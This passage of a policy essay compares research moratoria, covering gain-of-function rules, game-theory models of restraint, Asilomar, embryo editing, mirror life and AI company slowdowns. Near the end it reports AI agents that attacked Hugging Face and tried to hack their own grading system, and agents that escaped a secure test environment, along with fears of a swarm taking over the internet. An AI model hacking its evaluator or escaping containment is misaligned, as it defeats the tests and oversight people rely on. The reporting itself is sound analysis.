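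Better records of accidents and near misses would narrow the range of estimates, and governments could collect them whatever they decide about funding. These records would not help measure the risk of deliberate misuse, which both estimates leave out.

### What the research contributes

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from a University of Minnesota research centre, lists the usual claims that the research helps scientists predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and develop other countermeasures. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes a hospital's infection prevention director who thinks ending the funding undermines "our primary defense". These claims are reasonable, but they rarely include any measure of how much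 protection a particular kind of experiment has provided.

The claim about surveillance has some support. If scientists know which genetic changes help a bird virus spread among mammals, they can look for those changes in new samples. The CDC compiled an inventory of such changes in H5N1 in 2012. Lipsitch and Alison Galvani objected in 2014 that the same change can have different effects in different strains, and that monitoring is too patchy and slow for most warnings to arrive in time. They thought safer methods, such as studying isolated viral proteins, could provide much of the same knowledge. Where they are right, funders can promote those methods as substitute technologies without giving up the goal.

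The evidence that such research helps vaccine development differs by stage. Developers designed the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence, using earlier work on the structure of coronavirus proteins. They did not need anyone to have made a more dangerous coronavirus first. But the MERS exemptions show that some research caught by a broad definition may be important for testing vaccines. The 2026 policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products and countermeasures, but it is less clear how far this protects basic research that may lead to a product ten years later.

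In the earlier gap model, banning a defensive experiment lengthens the period of exposure, while banning a dangerous one shortens it or lowers the hazard. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) therefore has a strong point when it objects to the breadth of the rules. ASM (2026) supports robust oversight but warns that shutting down research in these categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

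Such investment would reduce accidents and be worthwhile under any policy. But it would do little about published results that help an attacker, and a well-trained laboratory can still make a mistake with a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices. For the few experiments that could start a pandemic, training cannot adequately replace the power to refuse funding.

### Tuberculosis and antibody studies

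The 2025 suspensions are the best evidence of how the broad wording works in practice, because the 2026 policy largely keeps the language of the order. About 20 of the 40 suspended projects involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden, dangerous epidemic. 虎嗅网 reports that some other suspended projects studied antibodies that the immune system produces against deadly viruses, and did not work directly with pathogens.

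If the usual view of tuberculosis is right, about half of the suspensions were false alarms, even before counting the antibody studies. That would not be a bad result for a first screening, but it is a poor one for a measure that halts research for more than a year. If the suspended work stopped completely, the tuberculosis projects had together lost more than 20 years of working time by September 2026. NIH could have kept the same broad screen and reduced the lost time by quickly releasing the projects that posed little risk, as it did with some of the MERS work after 2014.

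There is some reason to include tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. A strain that resisted the main drugs would be a serious danger even if it spread slowly. But highly resistant strains already circulate, so a laboratory strain would usually add less to the risk than an influenza virus with a new ability to spread. Reviewers could account for this difference by asking how much an escaped pathogen would add to the danger from those already circulating.

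Soon after the suspensions began, ASM (2025) wrote to NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, on behalf of 40 organisations. It argued that the suspensions would hamper the development of treatments and diagnostics and leave the country more vulnerable to infectious disease. The tuberculosis and antibody projects make that claim credible, although the signatories included researchers with an interest in keeping the funding.

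### Vague rules and cautious institutions

Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, supports tighter regulation but thinks nobody can yet tell what this policy will do. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that its possible implementations "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He had also cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other scientists warned that its vague wording could stop low-risk studies with large benefits.

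The policy's wording could easily lead to either outcome Lipsitch fears. Reviewers may approve nearly everything if they demand strong evidence that an experiment could harm society, or they could block much of microbiology if they accept any conceivable route to harm. A defender of the policy can answer that broad terms are necessary because nobody can list future dangers, and that the agencies' guidance will make the terms more precise. That answer is fair, provided the guidance includes worked examples of what is allowed as well as what is not.

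Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, is far more critical, telling Reardon that she thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. She added that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. In her view, the administration is betting that no infectious disease emergency will arise while it is in office.

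ASPR, the government's preparedness agency, denies in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy is meant to impede basic or applied research, and expects it to streamline oversight. The expedited review partly answers Gronvall's point about emergencies, but a 30-day review during an outbreak cannot make up for research that needed to start five years earlier.

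However, the penalties can chill research without anyone intending it, because they give institutions a strong reason for caution. Suppose a scientist declares a project safe when there is a chance *q* that it meets the definition of potentially dangerous research. Suppose also that a quarter of such declarations are audited, that audits catch every mistake, and that a scientist found to be mistaken loses the full five years of funding. The expected loss from declaring the project safe is 0.25 × 60*q*, or 15*q* months of funding. Declaring it potentially dangerous loses three months if the reviewers meet their target. A scientist who wanted only to protect the laboratory's funding should therefore declare the project potentially dangerous when *q* is above 20 per cent.

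If the penalty instead falls on a university with 100 similar laboratories, the threshold drops to 0.2 per cent. The university would then have reason to send almost everything to the reviewers or to discourage the work. These assumptions are deliberately harsh, since agencies will not audit that often or always impose the maximum penalty. Even so, a promise not to punish honest mistakes with institution-wide bans might reduce excess caution more than a faster review would. It would also reduce the workload of the review body, which cannot meet a 90-day target if universities refer thousands of harmless projects to it.

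Nobody has yet measured how many scientists have abandoned dangerous pathogen projects because of the policy. If pathogen researchers react as NIH career-grant holders did to the 2025 science cuts, more of them could abandon projects than lose funding, though those cuts were much broader than a rule for pathogen research.

### Who should decide

The strongest argument for the 2026 policy is that safety review lacked independence under earlier rules, because the agencies that wanted to fund an experiment also had much of the responsibility for judging whether it was safe. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted by 虎嗅网, Bhattacharya compares this to marking one's own homework. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he also emphasises enforcement and transparency. Nextgov reports his further argument that some categories of research are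 too risky to pursue.

An infection prevention consultant asked Infection Control Today what gap another oversight committee would fill. Independent review is a good answer, and naming the reviewers and publishing annual reports should help outsiders judge their work. But the body is less independent than its title suggests, because the funding agencies set it up, its members can include government officials, and it only makes recommendations. Except for projects it finds through audits, it also depends on scientists and agencies to identify what it should review.

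The claim that some research is too risky in any circumstance is convincing for an experiment that offers little knowledge and could plausibly start a pandemic, but it is harder to apply to less extreme cases. Under a footnote in the policy, reviewers should weigh benefits against harm in those cases, so the ban still involves the kind of judgement it appears to remove.

### Losing foreign partners

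The 2026 policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern such as China, and for research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern, even when the experiment is harmless. Agencies must check that laboratories in other foreign countries meet American safety standards. Segal told CIDRAP that the policy is a step towards bringing the rest of the world up to those standards.

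It may have that effect where a laboratory needs American money and can afford to improve. If the United States withdraws completely, it loses the right to impose conditions and much of its knowledge of what the laboratory is doing. The Wuhan grants show that such conditions can be weak in practice, so the loss may be smaller than it sounds. But a ban on American funding does not stop a foreign government from paying for the same work, and can only encourage other countries to end that work.

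Collaboration also matters for surveillance, because many new diseases first appear outside the United States. In October 2026 NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that researchers think this restriction conflicts with the network's mission. Searching for natural viruses carries some of the same risks as gain-of-function research, because collectors can become infected and a catalogue of dangerous viruses may help an attacker.

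The benefits of searching for unknown animal viruses are also uncertain. In the decade before 2020, American-funded teams found hundreds of them but gave no specific warning of COVID-19. Testing people who fall ill with unexplained infections, especially those who work with animals, would preserve much of the early warning while exposing fewer researchers to unknown viruses. It would still require partners in those people's countries.

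## Voluntary moratoria among scientists

Scientists in any country can join a voluntary moratorium, whoever funds them, and they can begin one without waiting for a legislature. Defunding is more limited because a government can withdraw only its own money, and researchers may continue with money from other sources. But nobody can force scientists to keep to a voluntary moratorium.

A voluntary moratorium is easiest to keep when few people can do the work, because the organisers can speak to all of them and everybody knows who has agreed. It is also easier to keep when the work is hard to hide, for example because it needs unusual materials, a large team or eventual publication. Scientists rely on colleagues for jobs, reviews and collaboration, so a bad reputation seriously harms their careers. Journals that refuse to publish the work and funders that refuse to pay for it remove most of what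 an academic could gain by breaking the moratorium.

People also need to know what would end a moratorium. Without a stated condition, researchers who want to resume may suspect the pause is really a ban, and those who fear the work cannot tell whether anyone has made it safe enough.

### What a pause is for

Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, studied twelve past moratoria to learn how one might work for climate engineering, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate. They found eighteen proposals for such a moratorium, but most did not explain what benefits it would bring or how. They sort moratoria by purpose, which largely determines what a pause should cover and when it should end.

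| Purpose | Who adopts it | What it covers | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Often the researchers themselves | The risky activity, but not the research needed to assess or control it | A credible assessment and working controls | Recombinant DNA research, 1974 |
| Conflict of principle | A government or other outside authority | Opponents want it broad, supporters want it narrow | The two sides disagree, so it may never end | American research on fetuses and embryos |
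| Bargaining | The parties to a negotiation | Steps that tempt one side and would provoke the other | An agreement, or the fading of the dispute | Nuclear weapons tests |

A moratorium meant to manage risk fails if it stops the experiments that would show how large the risk is, or if it ends before outsiders believe the danger has been dealt with. When the conflict is over principle, better evidence may change nothing, because opponents think the activity is wrong even if it is safe. A moratorium used for bargaining can be useful for decades without a formal resolution. By 2016, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was observing a moratorium on nuclear tests, although no comprehensive test ban treaty was in force.

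Real cases often mix these purposes. People who would prefer a ban may settle for a moratorium because it attracts allies worried only about risk. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, an American advisory commission concluded in 1997 that cloning a child was morally unacceptable. It relied heavily on the health risks to the child because its members struggled to agree on the ethical questions. If cloning became safe, most of that reasoning would no longer apply, but many opponents would object just as strongly.

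Administrative lapses can also block research after a moratorium has officially ended. In 1975 the American government lifted a moratorium on funding fetal research but required an ethics board to review proposals. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so proposals could no longer be approved.

### When restraint pays

Whether a laboratory keeps to a pause depends partly on what it expects the others to do. Suppose two laboratories could each gain *b* by running a dangerous experiment. Each laboratory loses *c* for every experiment that either of them runs, through the risk of an accident or through public anger that brings tighter rules for the whole field. A laboratory that waits while its rival goes ahead loses a further *l*, because the rival gets the credit. A laboratory that breaks the pause loses *r* in reputation, grants and publications.

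If the rival pauses, going ahead is worth *b* − *c* − *r*, and pausing is worth zero. If the rival goes ahead, doing the same is worth *b* − 2*c* − *r*, and pausing is worth −*c* − *l*. A laboratory should therefore go ahead regardless of its rival if *c* + *r* is less than *b*, and pause regardless of its rival if *c* + *r* is more than *b* + *l*. Between those values, it should do what it expects its rival to do.

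The table uses invented values of 3 for *b*, 2 for *c* and 2 for *l*.

| The laboratory's choice | Result if the rival pauses | Result if the rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −4 |
| Go ahead, no penalty | 1 | −1 |
| Go ahead, penalty of 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Go ahead, penalty of 4 | −3 | −5 |

Without a penalty, the two laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma in which both go ahead and each ends up with −1, although both would have been better off pausing. With a penalty of 2, a pause can hold only if each laboratory thinks the other is more likely than not to keep it. With a penalty of 4, the pause holds even if neither trusts the other.

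Trust is harder to maintain in a large field. Suppose one defector does as much damage as the rival in the table, and each of the other laboratories has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping the pause. With a penalty of 2, a laboratory that cares only about these payoffs should pause if there are up to 13 others, because the chance that all of them keep the pause is at least 51 per cent. With 14 others the chance drops to 49 per cent, and the laboratory should go ahead.

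Secrecy weakens the penalty in a similar way. If colleagues have only a 50% chance of discovering a violation, a penalty of 4 deters no better than a certain penalty of 2. If the chance of discovery is below 25%, the laboratories face the prisoner's dilemma again.

Herzog and Parson argue that a moratorium can overcome this problem by coordinating people's choices and putting pressure on the reluctant, and that funders and regulators can add incentives. They also point out that researchers may support a pause without believing it is necessary, because they fear alarmed outsiders will otherwise impose something worse. In the model, that fear is part of *c*, so a credible threat of legislation can strengthen a voluntary pause.

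### The unilateralist's curse

Pauses can fail even when nobody is selfish, because the laboratory most optimistic about an experiment's safety determines whether it goes ahead. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten well-meaning laboratories could each run a dangerous experiment, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one runs it is about 40 per cent.

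If each of ten laboratories has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the probability that at least one does so within five years is 92 per cent. That figure is too high for real laboratories, because people who read the same papers and talk to each other do not make independent mistakes. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be only 5 per cent in any year. The risk would still accumulate over time, so a long pause probably needs more than goodwill.

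Laboratories can reduce this risk by giving up some of their freedom to act on their own judgement. If none of the ten may proceed until a second laboratory independently agrees that the experiment is safe, the chance of a mistake in a single round falls from 40 per cent to about 9 per cent. If a majority must agree, it falls to about 3 in a million, although errors shared between laboratories would make the true figure much higher.

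Requiring everyone's consent would block too many safe experiments. If each of ten laboratories independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a safe experiment for a dangerous one, at least one will object about 40 per cent of the time. A reasonable compromise is a group decision by people who have assessed the evidence separately, and scientists came close to this in the best-known moratorium.

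### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 researchers published the first successful experiments in joining DNA from different sources, a technique called recombinant DNA. Other scientists worried that altered organisms might escape from laboratories, and that people might misuse the new ability to alter heredity. After a conference in June 1973, its organisers asked the president of the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee.

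The committee, a dozen scientists, replied in July 1974 with a letter that also appeared in *Science*. They asked colleagues worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to keep the recombinant DNA from spreading. The first type gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee also called for an international meeting and asked NIH to write guidelines.

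Some researchers thought the danger too small to justify stopping, but Herzog and Parson report that all of them complied. Circumstances strongly favoured compliance. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and committee members were giving up experiments of their own. The request left most genetics research untouched, and researchers would learn what came next at a meeting only seven months away.

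In February 1975 scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each category with precautions, many of which laboratories already used for highly infectious agents. They agreed to end the pause except for work with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and experiments using more than ten litres of culture. A minority strongly disagreed. Paul Berg, who had led the committee, later recalled that some scientists and officials were certain the research "was flirting with disaster".

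NIH's 1976 guidelines set four levels of physical containment and strongly recommended using strains of bacteria and viruses that were unlikely to spread to people. NIH chose not to make them binding regulations, because it wanted to issue them quickly and be able to change them. They formally covered only federally funded research, but the other federal research agencies adopted them too. So did most private biotechnology firms, which wanted to look prudent while Congress was considering stricter bills.

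Within months, NIH began revising the guidelines as evidence accumulated that the scientists had overestimated the risks. Laboratories have since done millions of experiments, and Herzog and Parson know of no hazardous incident. Asilomar was a very good response to what was mostly a false alarm. The pause was short and narrow, and the rules that replaced it were easy to relax. Asilomar is weaker evidence of how scientists would behave if a danger turned out to be real and they had to hold back for twenty years.

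The main criticism is that the decision involved too few people and addressed too narrow a question. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, report that participants at a recent workshop criticised the meeting for excluding the public. While NIH was finalising its guidelines, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings at which Mayor Alfred Vellucci told scientists from Harvard and MIT to speak in plain English. A local review board decided that the risks and benefits were not a matter for the "inner circles of the scientific establishment", and the city passed binding rules. Gillum and colleagues credit those rules with helping to attract the biotechnology company Biogen, which wanted clear and consistent regulation. The rules may have helped to attract Biogen, but a city with two of the world's leading universities would probably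 have attracted the industry anyway.

The Asilomar precautions were aimed at accidents. They did little to prevent deliberate misuse and did not settle whether anyone should alter the genes of future children. The researchers who paused bird flu experiments in 2012 had even less success in reassuring the public. Herzog and Parson attribute this to the pause favouring the researchers' interests too strongly.

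### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place so that researchers can change it, made altering children's genes a practical question. An edit to an embryo, egg or sperm can pass to every later generation. In 2015 several groups of scientists urged their colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. An international summit that December concluded that doing so would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society had reached a broad consensus, but nobody had the job of deciding when either condition had been met.

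He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, went ahead anyway. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) recounts that at the second summit, in 2018, he reported the birth of twin girls whose genomes he said he had modified to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. The case shows how little a penalty can do when colleagues learn only afterwards that one scientist has overridden the field's judgement, since punishment could not reverse the births.

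In March 2019, CRISPR specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a formal global moratorium on heritable gene editing, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Countries would agree not to allow pregnancies with edited embryos "unless certain conditions are met", rather than ban them permanently. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, strongly supported the idea, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reported that stem cell scientists disagreed about it. The third summit, in 2023, again concluded that nobody had shown the technique to be safe and effective.

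The punishment did affect academics. In a 2026 column that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, a journalist described hearing from scientists who privately favoured editing embryos but were mostly too timid to say so, no doubt with He Jiankui's fate in mind. Concern for reputation was sustaining the pause, but a moratorium is supposed to give people time to discuss a technology, and they cannot discuss it properly if one side is afraid to speak.

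#### Companies and the ten-year call

Since 2025 the main challenge has come from start-ups, whose founders do not need approval from a university or a grant committee. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics were considering using edited embryos in pregnancies. Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has invested in Preventive. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, told NPR (2025) that the company wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics.

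Three professional bodies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing in May 2025. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists supporting measures, including stronger legal prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. In the game above, these measures raise *r* and lower *b*. The bodies repeated their position that November, in response to commercial efforts, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

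One supplier, the Broad Institute, already applies such a limit. It developed two of the more precise editing methods, and its written licences forbid using them to make heritable changes, Undark reports. But non-profit institutions do not need a written licence for internal research, and a company working abroad may be hard to sue.

Laws now provide much of the restraint that the voluntary pause once did. No country allows heritable editing, and 70 have laws against it, according to an editorial in The Guardian (2026). The social scientist Ben Hurlbut says the US rider that keeps the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing such trials has "held a line". Companies have looked for places where such restrictions might not stop them. Preventive has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and Max Berry, co-founder of another biotechnology company, told a meeting in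 Berkeley that with enough money somebody could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three professional bodies think understanding the risks will take much more than a decade. Both estimates could be right, because implanting an edited embryo requires far less knowledge than showing that doing so is safe.

#### Whether the clock measures the right thing

Ten years may not be enough to meet even the technical condition. CRISPR can edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others. Clinicians can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so a clean result does not prove that the rest are sound. In 2020 an expert report by the American academies of science and medicine and Britain's Royal Society called it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell before a pregnancy begins.

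The science is nevertheless moving quickly. In 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on embryos not meant for pregnancies. "The cat's out of the bag," the biologist Alexis Komor told Scientific American for *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) responded to such progress by again calling for a temporary moratorium. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that by September, Origin Genomics was setting out to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

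The medical benefits of editing embryos are probably small for now. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have clinicians screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. When every embryo would inherit the disease, editing is the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which Undark cites, estimated that there are fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. But perhaps 200 couples in India are in this position because of the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, as are possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease.

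Berry concludes that the real use of heritable editing is enhancement, such as taller or cleverer children. Most such traits depend on many genes and on upbringing, so the technique may not work. But if enhancement is the aim, good safety data will not satisfy people who object to that aim. A ten-year pause to manage risk could therefore end with the safety questions answered but the conflict of principle unresolved. In May 2025, organisers of another international summit called for a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025).

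### Mirror life

Scientists have reached much broader agreement about mirror life, and did so before anyone could create it. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, and natural organisms consistently use one version of each of their main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. Immune systems and the viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might not recognise it, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment unchecked.

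In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they "would not pose extraordinary dangers". They also published a long technical report, which WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes as the first thorough assessment of the risks, although scientists had raised them informally for decades.

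Several of the scientists who wrote the warning had once hoped to make a mirror cell themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, stopped her own research towards one. "We're saying, 'We're not going to do it,'" she told the New York Times, in an interview quoted by ZME Science. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, at first replied, in 2010, that mirror pathogens could not infect people, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, but he later signed the warning. Calls for restraint are easier to trust from people who are giving something up, or who have changed their minds, than from rivals who want the field to slow down.

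The incentives also favour restraint. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make them without mirror organisms. WHO sees few other foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity and technical ambition. In the game above, *b* is small and *c* may be enormous, so a laboratory that accepts the warning should pause whatever its rivals do. The remaining danger comes from people who do not accept the warning or who want to cause harm.

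#### How institutions responded

As recently as 2019, the United States National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to design and build mirror cells. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that several American funders have now refused to support research aimed at mirror life or told grant-holders to avoid enabling it. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The American ban on federal funding for dangerous research, published in July 2026, also mentions mirror organisms.

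Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, urge as many funders as possible, especially the largest, to join the commitment not to fund the creation of mirror bacteria, because a researcher refused by one funder may find another. They know of nobody now trying to create mirror bacteria. Creating them would probably take more than ten years, though an effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might be faster. At that price, refusals by a modest number of large funders could stop almost any project conducted openly.

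At a conference in February 2025, fifty years after the Asilomar meeting, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, a brief published on 9 March 2026 by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that creating such organisms is at least a decade away and calls for international action, such as a dedicated global forum, to define "red lines" well before then.

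None of these bodies can force a laboratory to stop. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted an immediate moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life. He thought this was a simple request.

At an American workshop in October 2025, Gillum and colleagues polled about 125 participants, many of them involved in university biosafety or federal oversight. Only 27 per cent wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, while 31 per cent opposed a prohibition and 42 per cent were unsure. Yet 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation, and the organisers reported a consensus by the end that efforts to make self-replicating mirror organisms should not go ahead. People can oppose an experiment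 without wanting to outlaw it, but the poll suggests that agreement is less widespread outside the group of leading scientists than the public statements imply.

#### Where to draw the line

Most of the dispute is about the steps that come before a living mirror organism.

| Work | Possible benefit | Usual view |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mirror molecules | Longer-lasting drugs, research tools | Continue under existing safety rules |
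| Mirror ribosomes and other parts of a cell | Easier production of large mirror molecules | Disputed |
| Self-replicating mirror organisms | Few that chemistry cannot provide | Do not create |

A ribosome is the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror proteins in a test tube, which would help drug developers, but it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Some scientists therefore think nobody should make one. Fady would also prefer that, but he could accept the use of mirror ribosomes outside cells if researchers never put them into an organism or synthetic cell.

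The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, recommends distinguishing clearly between mirror components and anything that can replicate itself. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation that studies future science, also prefers narrow red lines to sweeping rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A ban that starts at replication is easy to explain and allows useful chemistry to continue, but it applies only late in the research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that progress on the components could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so that more people could attempt it.

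The more laboratories are able to take the last step, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly judge it safe and proceed, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each laboratory had an independent 5 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would do so is 14 per cent with three laboratories and 79 per cent with thirty. A moratorium that drew the line at the ribosome would keep the number of capable laboratories small, but it would also stop work that has real benefits and a less certain connection to the danger.

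Participants at the October workshop suggested a middle course of "evidence gates", meaning specified scientific milestones that would trigger a review before anyone went further. Such gates require monitoring. Slides from a National Academies workshop propose preventing the creation of mirror genomes and consider a system for monitoring purchases of mirror oligonucleotides, the short strands of DNA or RNA from which researchers could build such a genome. Orders placed with suppliers would reveal a project years before a publication did, providing the kind of visibility that was missing in 2018. Conflicts of interest also need to be managed. Cuéllar and colleagues note that the scientists who know most about where to draw a line may want to protect their own research.

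Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium, but it is less certain that immune systems would fail to detect one. Fady's institute has listed experiments to test such questions, none of which requires technology that would help create a mirror organism. A good moratorium would allow this work to continue.

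Unlike the proposed ten-year moratorium on genome editing, the restraint on mirror life has no fixed end date and lasts until somebody produces convincing evidence of safety. This is sensible if, as WHO expects, nobody could protect every affected species and the wider environment, because more time would not produce an adequate defence. The restraint also has to hold for decades, in many countries, as the work becomes cheaper. An international group set up to recommend where guardrails should go has co-chairs from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, including the presidents of the European Research Council and the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

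## Voluntary slowdowns among AI companies

An AI company that slows down loses ground in its main business, often to rivals only a few months behind, whereas biologists who gave up mirror life lost an experiment with few practical uses. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see this as a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the laboratories in the model of scientific moratoria. Investors add to the pressure against slowing down. AI stocks fell in September 2026, in the days after several companies' leaders endorsed a slowdown.

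### The 2023 letter and the calls of mid-2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. No leading company stopped and no government intervened. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company within four months.

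In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks the letter came too early. He compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, proposed that laboratories find ways to verify that their rivals had slowed down, so that nobody could get ahead in secret. OpenAI had published a different view a day earlier, arguing that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Sceptics also noticed the timing of Anthropic's call, which came days after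 the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, as Scientific American pointed out.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, because competition discourages any one company or country from doing so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

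### Nine hours in September

Amodei went further on 12 September and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

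The other companies' leaders responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, whose company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and that evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of these statements included a rate, a date or a limit. Altman made the only concrete promise, saying OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access to its work.

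David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were really seeking rules that favoured them or trying to influence the election. President Trump's opposition was also among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The White House later became somewhat more receptive. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to admitting outside evaluators.

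Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Such a pause may be sensible, but responding to an accident is different from slowing down before anything goes wrong.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed, mostly through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that this reduces the value of a subscription.

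American competition law prohibits agreements between rivals that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Safety is a poor defence for such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the court reasoned that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

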